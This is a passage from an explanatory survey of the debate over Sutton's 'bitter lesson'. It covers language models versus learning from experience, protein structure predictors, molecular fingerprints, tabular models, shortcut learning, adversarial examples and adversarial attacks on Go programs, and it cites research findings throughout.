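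*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but argues that such a system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

### Whether language models follow the lesson

Language models learn from trillions of words without anyone writing out the grammar, and many people took the essay as a reason to build larger ones, but Sutton disagrees. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people can produce competence but probably not superhuman ability in many important fields, because the best human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. Silver and Sutton want programs that learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards measured in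 the world. For example, a health assistant's reward might depend on the user's sleep and resting heart rate. If an expert rated its advice instead, the assistant could not discover a good strategy that the expert underrates.

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They allow for this kind of start, writing that a small amount of human data may support a large amount of independent learning.

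Sutton was more critical of language models when he spoke with Patel. He said that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and that he expects systems trained on experience to overtake them. In his view, a model that predicts text learns what a person would say, not what would happen next in the world. He also argued that such a model has no goal, so it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing.

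Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then train it on experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out, but said that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice, perhaps because people get locked into it. The history of Go doesn't support "always", since AlphaGo Master started from human games and still outplayed the top professionals. Nor was DeepMind locked in, since it then built a program that learned without human games.

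Part of the dispute comes from a change in what Sutton means by human knowledge. In 2019 he warned against building in "how we think we think", meaning researchers' own theories. A language model learns from text people wrote, as AlphaGo learned from games people played, and nobody builds such a theory into it. It can therefore avoid hand-made features, as the essay advises, and still depend on human examples. By August 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they made it possible to use far more computation than before but rely on the internet, which is finite.

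Patel replied to the interview in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He first gave the strongest form of Sutton's case. Most of a language model's computation goes into running it for users, and the model learns nothing while it runs, which is a poor use of computation by Sutton's own standard. But Patel argued that models need imitation as a starting point before they can learn from experience. Models have won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, and he thinks nobody could have trained them to do so from scratch.

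The arithmetic supports Patel's argument. If a model solves a problem in 15% of its attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of containing at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one batch in 62,500 contains a success. Go programs avoid this problem because every game has a winner, however badly both sides play. AlphaZero's success from random play is therefore a weak guide to what would happen with mathematics or programming.

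Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, taking the analogy from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. He argues that an economy could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels, but that this is no reason to burn coal forever. He thinks a method that needs no human data will probably work best in the end, so he and Sutton disagree mainly about whether language models are a step toward it.

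### Synthetic data and the plans of 2026

Developers who are short of human text increasingly train on text generated by other models. Sutton called this "just a big mistake" in the Sequoia interview. He argued that the world is far more complex than any program that generates data about it, so the data will be wrong in ways that matter. Khurram Javed, his former student, added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving companies that train largely in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators. He wants a program to build its own simulator from experience and correct it when its predictions are wrong.

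The published evidence only partly supports Sutton. The Next Web's August 2026 report on the interview describes a 2024 paper in which models got worse when researchers trained them repeatedly on their own output. Other researchers found that this happens when synthetic text replaces human text, but not when developers add it to the human text. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens. The objection is weakest for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

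AlphaZero's games were also synthetic, in the sense that no person played them. But the program generated them itself, the games became harder as it improved, and the rules determined who won. Sutton objects to data that people have to design and approve.

Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 to build programs that never stop learning, and Sequoia Capital's *Training Data* lists Silver at another new company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a similar aim. Sutton and Silver now have a commercial interest in being right. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton told a Shanghai conference that month that nobody can yet build his proposed design in full, and that general AI may be 5, 10 or even 20 years away. The forecast that such systems will overtake language models therefore rests on the older cases. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an observation about 70 years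 of history and need not hold for the next 70.

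## Proteins, molecules and tables, where the results are mixed (2020 to 2026)

The contests that Sutton used as evidence were mostly settled by 2019. Newer contests over the shapes of proteins, the properties of small molecules and predictions from tables are still undecided. Data in these fields is often scarce or noisy, and people know something useful about the problem before training starts.

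### What AlphaFold 2 built in

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Determining one shape in the laboratory takes months or years. By 2021 researchers had done it for about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. In CASP14, a blind test held in 2020, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

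AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins and aligns their sequences. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. Earlier programs measured these paired changes with a fixed formula. AlphaFold 2 learned to interpret the alignments, partly by filling in residues hidden during training. Its accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than 100 adds little.

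AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table with a list of numbers for every pair of residues. Distances in a real object must be consistent: if residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C are at most 9 apart. The network therefore updates each pair's entry using the two other sides of every triangle the pair belongs to. This design doesn't force the distances to obey the rule, but it makes the rule easier to learn. It also takes a lot of computation, because a chain of 1,000 residues has about a billion combinations of a pair and a third residue.

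The last stage gives each residue a position and an orientation, and compares residues partly by the distances between points attached to them. Rotating the whole protein leaves those distances unchanged, so the predicted shape can't depend on which way the protein faces.

These are inductive biases, and AlphaFold 2 has few hand-made features in the older sense. It has no formula for scoring hydrogen bonds, for example, but still builds them correctly. Jumper and colleagues say the built-in geometry lets the network learn far more efficiently from limited data. When they removed components one at a time, they found that many of them contributed to the accuracy.

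### What AlphaFold 3 removed

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug molecules. AlphaFold 2 described structures using orientations and angles specific to amino acids, which were awkward to use for other molecules. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced AlphaFold 2's last stage with a diffusion model, which learns to recover atom positions from copies with random noise added. The new stage has no built-in rotational symmetry. The team also shortened the alignment-processing part to four blocks of layers, but left the 48 blocks containing the triangle updates largely unchanged.

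AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2 on single proteins and on complexes. Too much else changed at the same time to attribute this improvement to the removals. However, the team had already found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's last stage reduced its accuracy only slightly.

The newer design had drawbacks. Many molecules have a mirror-image form that behaves differently in the body. On a test of proteins with small molecules, AlphaFold 3 predicted the wrong form in 4.4% of cases, although its input included the correct one. It also tended to predict compact structure in parts of proteins that are actually loose. The team reduced this problem by training it on predictions from an extended version of AlphaFold 2, which shows such parts as long loops, so training data now supplied some of what the older design had provided.

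### SimpleFold

Apple's SimpleFold goes much further. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed the alignments, the pair table, the triangle updates and the built-in symmetry, and used standard transformer layers throughout. During training, the program mixes a true structure x with random noise ε:

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε,

where t runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the true structure. The network learns to predict the direction x − ε. Suppose one coordinate is really 8 and the noise is −2. Halfway along, the mixture is 3 and the right direction is 10, so moving at that rate for the remaining half gives 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. To predict a new structure, the program starts from noise and takes hundreds of small steps of this kind.

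SimpleFold still depends on knowledge about proteins. ESM2, a separate language model trained on protein sequences, supplies a description of each residue and largely replaces the alignments. A rule-based chemistry program supplies a reference shape for each amino acid. Training penalises errors in the distances between nearby atoms and rotates the structures at random so that the network can learn the symmetry.

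The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall shape matches, where 1 is a perfect match. CAMEO22 has 183 proteins and the harder CASP14 set has 70. The parameter counts leave out the language models.

| Model | Evolutionary information | Pair table | Parameters | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignments | Yes | 95 million | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Language model | Yes | 710 million | 0.853 | 0.701 |
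| SimpleFold, medium | Language model | No | 687 million | 0.829 | 0.680 |
| SimpleFold, largest | Language model | No | 2.86 billion | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but is far behind on CASP14, the harder one. ESMFold is the more informative comparison, because it also uses a language model in place of alignments but keeps the pair table. At about the same size, SimpleFold does worse than ESMFold on both sets. With four times the parameters and more training data, it does better than ESMFold only on CASP14. Wang and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 2 stayed accurate on CASP14 partly because it can copy from known structures of related proteins, called templates, but they report in their appendix that they ran it without templates.

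SimpleFold matched or beat AlphaFold 2 on proteins for which alignments provide little information. On 62 proteins designed from scratch, SimpleFold scored 0.852 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.831. Both did poorly on 77 natural proteins without known relatives, with SimpleFold scoring 0.433 and AlphaFold 2 scoring 0.430.

SimpleFold's speed advantage is also smaller than its computation per pass suggests. One pass through the largest SimpleFold uses about a twentieth as much computation as one through AlphaFold 2, but SimpleFold needs many more passes. With the 500 steps used in the accuracy tests, it took 37 seconds on a protein of 256 residues, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 2. At 1,024 residues, both took about 111 seconds. These times presumably exclude AlphaFold 2's search for related sequences, which can be slow.

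The largest SimpleFold learned from about 160,000 experimental structures and nearly 9 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, so it may have learned indirectly from the modules it leaves out. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the medium version on experimental structures alone, and it scored 0.785 on CAMEO22 and 0.606 on CASP14. They then repeatedly had it predict more structures and retrained it on the confident predictions, which raised the scores to 0.805 and 0.649. Using predictions from the specialised models instead had raised them to 0.829 and 0.680, about twice the improvement. A general-purpose network can therefore learn to predict protein structures without training on specialised models' predictions, but not yet as accurately.

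Another claimed strength of SimpleFold is that it can generate several shapes for one sequence, which matters because real proteins move. Without extra training, its predictions of how much different proteins move had a correlation of 0.44 with detailed simulations, compared with 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. *Polyformer* (2026), which introduces a rival model, found much less variety in SimpleFold's predictions for two protein segments that should be flexible. For each segment, 298 of 300 predictions had nearly the same rigid shape, and the other two were misfolded. SimpleFold has a setting for randomness, so part of the disagreement may come from how each team ran it.

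### Whether pairs and alignments are still needed

A chat model can also learn to predict how proteins fold. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) froze the weights of Qwen3-8B, added about 700 million trainable ones, and gave the model residue descriptions from a protein language model. A single linear layer turns the chat model's internal representations into a position and orientation for each residue. On 334 proteins from the FoldBench test, RumiFold scored 0.840, compared with 0.832 for the medium SimpleFold, but SimpleFold was more accurate in local detail and did better on CAMEO22 and CASP14. RumiFold was also trained partly on AlphaFold's predictions.

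Lu and colleagues found that starting from Qwen's trained weights worked better than starting from shuffled or random ones. This suggests that something Qwen learned from text helps with proteins, though random weights are a severe disadvantage when training can't change them.

Most teams have kept the pair table and tried to reduce the computation it needs or make it larger. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) removes the more computationally demanding of AlphaFold 3's two triangle updates. *SeedFold* (2025) makes the part of the network that handles pairs up to four times wider, and reports beating AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and protein complexes. *Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, 2026) still calls triangle updates core operations, but its version needs computation proportional to L² log L for L residues,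 instead of L³. For 1,000 residues, that is roughly 10 million steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors.

ESMFold's developers found that removing the pair processing hurt performance more than reducing the last stage to something trivial, according to *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, a post on the research group blog Blopig.

Language models have only partly replaced alignments. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, trained one on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on top of it. Biohub reports that ESMFold2, without alignments, was better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. But it also says that adding alignments can improve accuracy on difficult structures.

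### Molecular fingerprints

Drug researchers want to predict whether a small molecule will, for example, damage the liver or block a particular protein. The standard hand-made description of a molecule is the *extended-connectivity fingerprint*, or ECFP. A program gives each atom a number based on properties such as its element, charge and number of neighbours. It then combines each atom's number with its neighbours' numbers into a new one that represents the atom and everything one bond away. Usually a second round extends this to two bonds.

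Without its hydrogens, ethanol is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen. The program starts with three pieces, one per atom. The first round adds three more: the end carbon with its neighbour, the oxygen with its neighbour, and the middle carbon with both. A second round adds nothing, because the piece centred on the middle carbon already covers the whole chain. A fixed formula then assigns each piece to a position in a list, which typically has 2,048 positions, and the count version of the fingerprint records how many pieces fall at each one. Chemists wrote the rule for finding the pieces but didn't choose them individually.

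Researchers have tried to replace fingerprints with networks pretrained on large collections of molecules. In *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025) compared 28 of these models on 25 classification datasets and rated them from head-to-head results. Only one, CheMeleon, ranked above the ECFP count fingerprint. On further datasets, neither had a clear advantage, and Praski and colleagues recommend trying both.

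CheMeleon is an unusual example to cite for learned representations, because its developers pretrained it to predict the values of hand-made chemical descriptors. The benchmark tested ready-made embeddings, and retraining a whole network for each task might give a different result. Still, 27 of the 28 models failed to beat a short program that involves no training. A likely reason is that datasets of this kind often contain only hundreds or thousands of molecules, and laboratories can get different results for the same molecule.

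### Built-in symmetry as computation grows

Chemists also use networks called interatomic potentials, which replace slow quantum calculations of a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. If the whole molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A network is *equivariant* if it guarantees this behavior.

Ordinary transformers have to learn the symmetry, and Blopig explains why this is hard. When the usual position encoding is extended to three dimensions, the similarity between two atoms is roughly cos Δx + cos Δy + cos Δz, where the Δs are the differences between their coordinates. Two atoms 0.2 apart (in scaled units) have a similarity of 2.98, whether they are separated along one axis or diagonally between two. At a distance of 2, the similarity is 1.58 along an axis but 1.31 on the diagonal. The network therefore has to learn to correct for direction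 before it can judge distance reliably.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Johann Brehmer and colleagues tested whether enough data or computation can make up for a lack of built-in symmetry. They trained equivariant and ordinary transformers to predict the motion of simulated rigid objects, varying the network size, the amount of data and the length of training. The equivariant network needed less data, but the ordinary one could close that gap if it trained for long enough on rotated copies. When both used the same amount of computation, the equivariant network was more accurate at every level tested. This is good evidence that built-in symmetry can still help at larger scales, though it comes from one simulated problem and from far less computation than the largest models use.

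Developers of interatomic potentials remain divided over whether to build symmetry into their models. Meta's UMA, released in 2025 and trained on about half a billion structures, is equivariant. Orbital Materials' Orb models are not equivariant, which helps make them fast. In October 2025, researchers at Berkeley showed that an ordinary transformer trained on atomic coordinates could reach errors competitive with those of an equivariant network given the same training computation. But even when average error is low, small violations of the symmetry can add up over a long simulation, and an isolated molecule may start to spin for no physical reason.

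### Trees, tables and TabPFN

A hospital or bank usually keeps its data in tables, with a row for each patient or customer and a column for each measurement. People chose and named the columns, so a table is already a set of hand-made features. The usual model for such data is *gradient-boosted trees*. A decision tree makes a prediction from a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one column, such as whether a person is over 40. Boosting adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. If the trees so far predict a price of 300,000 for a house that sold for 340,000, the next tree is trained to predict the 40,000 difference.

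*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), by Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues, compared the two approaches on 45 datasets with up to about 10,000 training rows each. Trees did better than deep networks, even after a long search for good network settings. The team then altered the data to see what narrowed the gap. Networks tended to learn smooth functions, while the correct output for tabular data often jumps when an input crosses a threshold. Irrelevant columns also harmed simple networks more than trees.

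The most revealing change was to rotate the data, which replaces each column with a mixture of all of them. Age and income might become 0.8 × age + 0.6 × income and 0.8 × income − 0.6 × age. A simple network learns about equally well from either version, but a tree needs each column to mean something by itself. After the rotation, the networks outperformed the trees, so much of the trees' advantage had come from using columns that people had made meaningful. Treating all rotations alike helps with proteins because a protein's orientation doesn't change its structure, but it hurts with tables because it ignores the meaning of the original columns.

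The survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that tree-based models cope well with missing values and categorical columns. It also warns that the advantages of new deep learning methods sometimes shrink when researchers test the methods on more datasets.

TabPFN, which began at the University of Freiburg, is a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables before it receives any real data. Its developers generate each table from a random web of causes and effects and train the network to predict one column from the others. A user then gives it a table in which some rows have answers, and it predicts the missing answers without further training. The 2025 version was designed for up to 10,000 rows. In the developers' classification tests, it did better in 2.8 seconds than the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. A later version that year raised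 the limit to 50,000 rows.

Results on TabArena, a continuously updated benchmark, were more mixed in 2025. Boosted trees were still strong, and deep networks matched them when researchers gave the networks enough time and averaged several of them. Pretrained models such as TabPFN did best on small tables.

In a 2024 study, Andrej Tschalzev and colleagues at the University of Mannheim took ten datasets from Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, and reproduced the preparation steps of expert competitors. The hand-made columns improved both trees and neural networks and reduced the differences between them. A column for debt divided by income, for example, can help a tree because a tree that splits on debt and income separately needs many splits to approximate one fixed ratio. Contests may exaggerate the benefit, because competitors try many columns and keep the best. The study also came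 out before the 2025 versions of TabPFN.

### Data size, noise and exactness

Models with fewer built-in assumptions generally benefit more from extra data, as the Vision Transformer did, and that data can be synthetic or come from other models. TabPFN can do well on a table with a few hundred rows because it was trained on millions of synthetic tables. SimpleFold was trained mostly on protein structures predicted by other programs. Hand-made features are safest when there is no good way to generate or borrow more examples. Welling described this situation, and it is the usual one for drug molecules.

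Noise makes a small dataset effectively smaller. If the random error in each measurement doubles, an average needs four times as many measurements to be equally precise. A flexible network can also learn the errors. Noise therefore probably gives fingerprints and trees an advantage over such networks, though neither the molecular benchmark nor TabArena was designed to isolate this effect.

The equivariant network's lead at every budget fits Rezende's view that Sutton's lesson applies less where knowledge is strong and easy to express mathematically. But a network can also learn an exact symmetry easily from rotated examples. A program can generate any number of these without introducing error, so leaving the symmetry out of the network may increase computation more than it reduces accuracy. A program can't generate real relatives of a protein by a similar exact rule. Built-in knowledge doesn't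 have to be exact to be useful, though. ECFP assumes that small pieces largely determine how a molecule behaves, which is only roughly true, and most pretrained models still can't beat it.

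## Learned features that fail outside their training data (2013 to 2026)

Learned features won contests, such as ImageNet, that mostly tested programs on the same kind of data they had trained on. A network can do well on such a test by relying on a pattern, like the third input in the XOR example, that may not hold in other data. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Real shortcuts are harder to notice than the one in that example, because nobody lists the features a network uses.

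### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a patient-care network in Indiana. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

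A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also scored lower on each of the original sources separately, with 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH ones.

The combined score could be higher than both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose a program rates every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, whatever the lungs look like. If we randomly pair an X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH in about 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs, and the program ranks these correctly. In another 25% or so, both are from the same place, and the program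 is right half the time by chance. Its AUC is about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they scored such a program on the real test set.

A network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was correct for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It relied partly on the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to tell left from right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

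To test whether the pneumonia networks used this information, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two places changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia at the NIH (%) | AUC, same two places | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
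| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the networks scored higher on X-rays from the same two hospitals and lower on X-rays from Indiana. This controlled comparison is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

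Training on both hospitals may still have been worthwhile. The original network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725), though with so few cases the differences could be due to chance. But its score of 0.931 was not a reliable estimate of how well it would perform at a new hospital.

Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. This shortcut would work at many hospitals, but the network might miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet.

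Choosing features by hand would remove the more obvious shortcuts, such as the metal marker, but differences between scanners can still affect hand-made measurements.

### Texture and shape

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton describe image networks as combining edges into parts of objects, which suggests that the networks recognise things by their shape, as people do. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used a program to make pictures that combined the shape of one object, such as a cat, with the texture of another, such as elephant skin. Ten people and four networks trained on ImageNet sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. The researchers told the people that there was no right or wrong answer.

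Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise, but all four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures. They could therefore recognise the cat in an ordinary photograph, but when it had elephant skin, they chose the texture more often than the shape.

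Texture works well as a shortcut on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top-5 accuracy was still 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

To remove the shortcut, the team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The small-patch network got only 10.0% right when trained and tested on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape 81% of the time in the conflict test. The team also tested it on distortions it had not trained on, including noise and changes in contrast, and it did better than the ordinary network on all of them except blurring.

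This network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, with a top-5 accuracy of 82.6%. When the team trained a network on both kinds of picture and then on ordinary photographs alone, its top-5 accuracy was 93.3%, slightly higher than the standard network's. It also scored 75.1 on a separate test of locating objects, compared with 70.7 for the standard network.

The network design stayed the same, so the training pictures must have caused the change. But repainting also makes the pictures more varied, and some of the extra robustness may have come from that variety rather than from the preference for shape. Either way, people introduced the idea that shape matters more than surface through the training examples, just as they had introduced a different idea through AlexNet's mirrored photographs.

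Later networks came much closer to people on the conflict test without training on repainted pictures. In 2023, Google's ViT-22B chose the shape about 87% of the time, and a classifier built from Google's image generator Imagen did so about 99% of the time, slightly above the human figure. Both had learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. The earlier networks' preference for texture therefore came from how researchers trained them, and learned features don't have to share it.

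### Predictive features that people can't see

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network could misclassify a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered pictures *adversarial examples*. Many researchers treated them as flaws in the networks, caused by too little data or by the mathematics of inputs with thousands of dimensions.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation. Suppose the label y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and a feature f turns each image x into a number. The feature is *useful* if y × f(x) is above zero on average, so that it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image. A feature with an average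 of 0.3 is useful, but if an invisible change can shift it by 0.5 in either direction, an attacker can bring the average down to −0.2, so the feature is not robust. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using it, because training measures only how well a feature predicts the label.

To test whether such features exist in real photographs, the team built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they took a picture of a dog, computed a tiny change that made a standard network classify it as a cat, and labelled the altered picture "cat". A person would still see a dog, so only the invisible change connected the picture to its label. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

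They chose the new labels in two ways. In one version, they picked a label at random for each picture, so what a person could see gave almost no information about the label. In the other, they gave every picture in a category the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that learned from the visible dogs in that version would misclassify real dogs as cats.

| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 (%) | Correct on a simplified ImageNet (%) |
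|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with a fixed wrong label for each category | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so guessing would get about 10% right. The new networks did far better, although every picture they trained on would look mislabelled to a person. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and help identify them.

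Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, using a network trained to withstand attacks to produce pictures containing mainly the features that network relied on. A new network trained on those pictures in the ordinary way was fairly accurate and much harder to fool than one trained on the original pictures.

Their explanation also accounts for why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data would pick up the same fragile patterns. When the team trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

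Other researchers have raised several objections. Gabriel Goh found that the altered pictures with random labels leak a little information through robust features, which could explain a small part of the 63.3% but not the result with fixed wrong labels, where the robust features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network but teach a new one nothing useful about real photographs, so at least some adversarial examples are just flaws. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's particular weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that fragile, predictive features are enough to cause adversarial examples.

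The experiment suggests that a learned representation can predict well without finding the same categories as people. These features generalise well to new photographs of the same kind, so training a network only for accuracy does not discourage their use, but they fail when somebody deliberately changes them. A person designing features by hand would never have included them. Leaving them out would have reduced accuracy somewhat but also removed one way to attack the system. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation of its decisions can be both accurate and meaningful to people.

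### Go programs that lose to weak play

A Go program that trains against itself constantly faces a strong opponent that can exploit its mistakes, which might make its learned features less likely to fail. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

Their first attacker made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked when KataGo played with little or no search. After KataGo was given a hand-written rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

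The team trained a second attacker against the version with this rule. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't detect the danger until a move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo well above human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer.

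Amateurs beat this attacker easily, because it plays badly and they recognise when an encircling group is in danger. The weakness was therefore specific to the programs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. People have since beaten several other strong Go programs in the same way.

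*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three attempts to repair the weakness. First, KataGo's developer had already started a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions containing these rings. Second, Tseng's team ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. Third, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. They did this because the developer had suggested that convolution might lead the network to judge a group's safety only from nearby stones, which would fail for large rings.

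The first two repairs worked well against the attackers used in training. The team then trained new attackers, or trained old ones further, against each repaired program.

| Repaired program | Simulations per move | Games won by the attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| Extra practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of training, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42 |
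| Nine rounds of training, against a separate new attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of training, against the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The repairs made attacks harder, and the new attacker in the fourth and fifth rows almost never won once the program searched further. But every repaired program still lost often to some attacker that used rings, even though the variations would make little difference to a person. The programs had learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

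The transformer also lost, so convolution is probably not the main cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may seldom reach such positions, because neither side makes the moves that lead to them. If so, this is another failure on data unlike the training data, even though the program generated its own training data and could have produced any legal position.

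The removal of human knowledge does not fully explain these failures, since KataGo takes liberties and ladders as inputs and was still vulnerable. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move by exploiting the rule against repeating a position, although one of KataGo's inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids. None of the three repairs gave the network an input that marks encircled groups, so the tests don't show whether such an input would help. The rule against early passing suggests that a person can write a rule to fix a weakness that is easy to define exactly, but the many variations of the ring make such a rule harder to write.

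### Training networks on human judgements of similarity

The texture experiment helped a network by changing its pictures. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) changed the representation more directly, using people's judgements of which things are alike. Ordinary vision networks tend to be good at close comparisons, such as between breeds of dog, but worse at broad ones. One Vision Transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, probably because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

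The judgements came from a public collection in which 12,340 people chose the odd one out from sets of three pictures, giving 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. A network can do the same task by comparing its internal descriptions of the pictures, which are lists of numbers. For each pair, it multiplies the two lists together, number by number, and adds up the results to get a similarity score. If the three pairs score 2, 1 and 0, a standard formula gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% of being the most similar pair, so the picture outside the first pair is the most likely odd one out.

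The team started with a large pretrained network and learned one adjustment to its descriptions, x′ = Wx + b, where x is the original description and W and b are learned numbers. They trained the network's probabilities to match an estimate of how people's answers would be divided, so it also learned which choices people find difficult. A penalty kept W from changing the existing relationships too much. The adjusted network, called the teacher, agreed with people's choices 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 67%.

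The teacher then labeled 10 million sets of three ImageNet pictures, far too many to show to people. In each set, two pictures came from one group of similar images and the third from another. The team trained several other networks to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty to keep their weights close to their original values.

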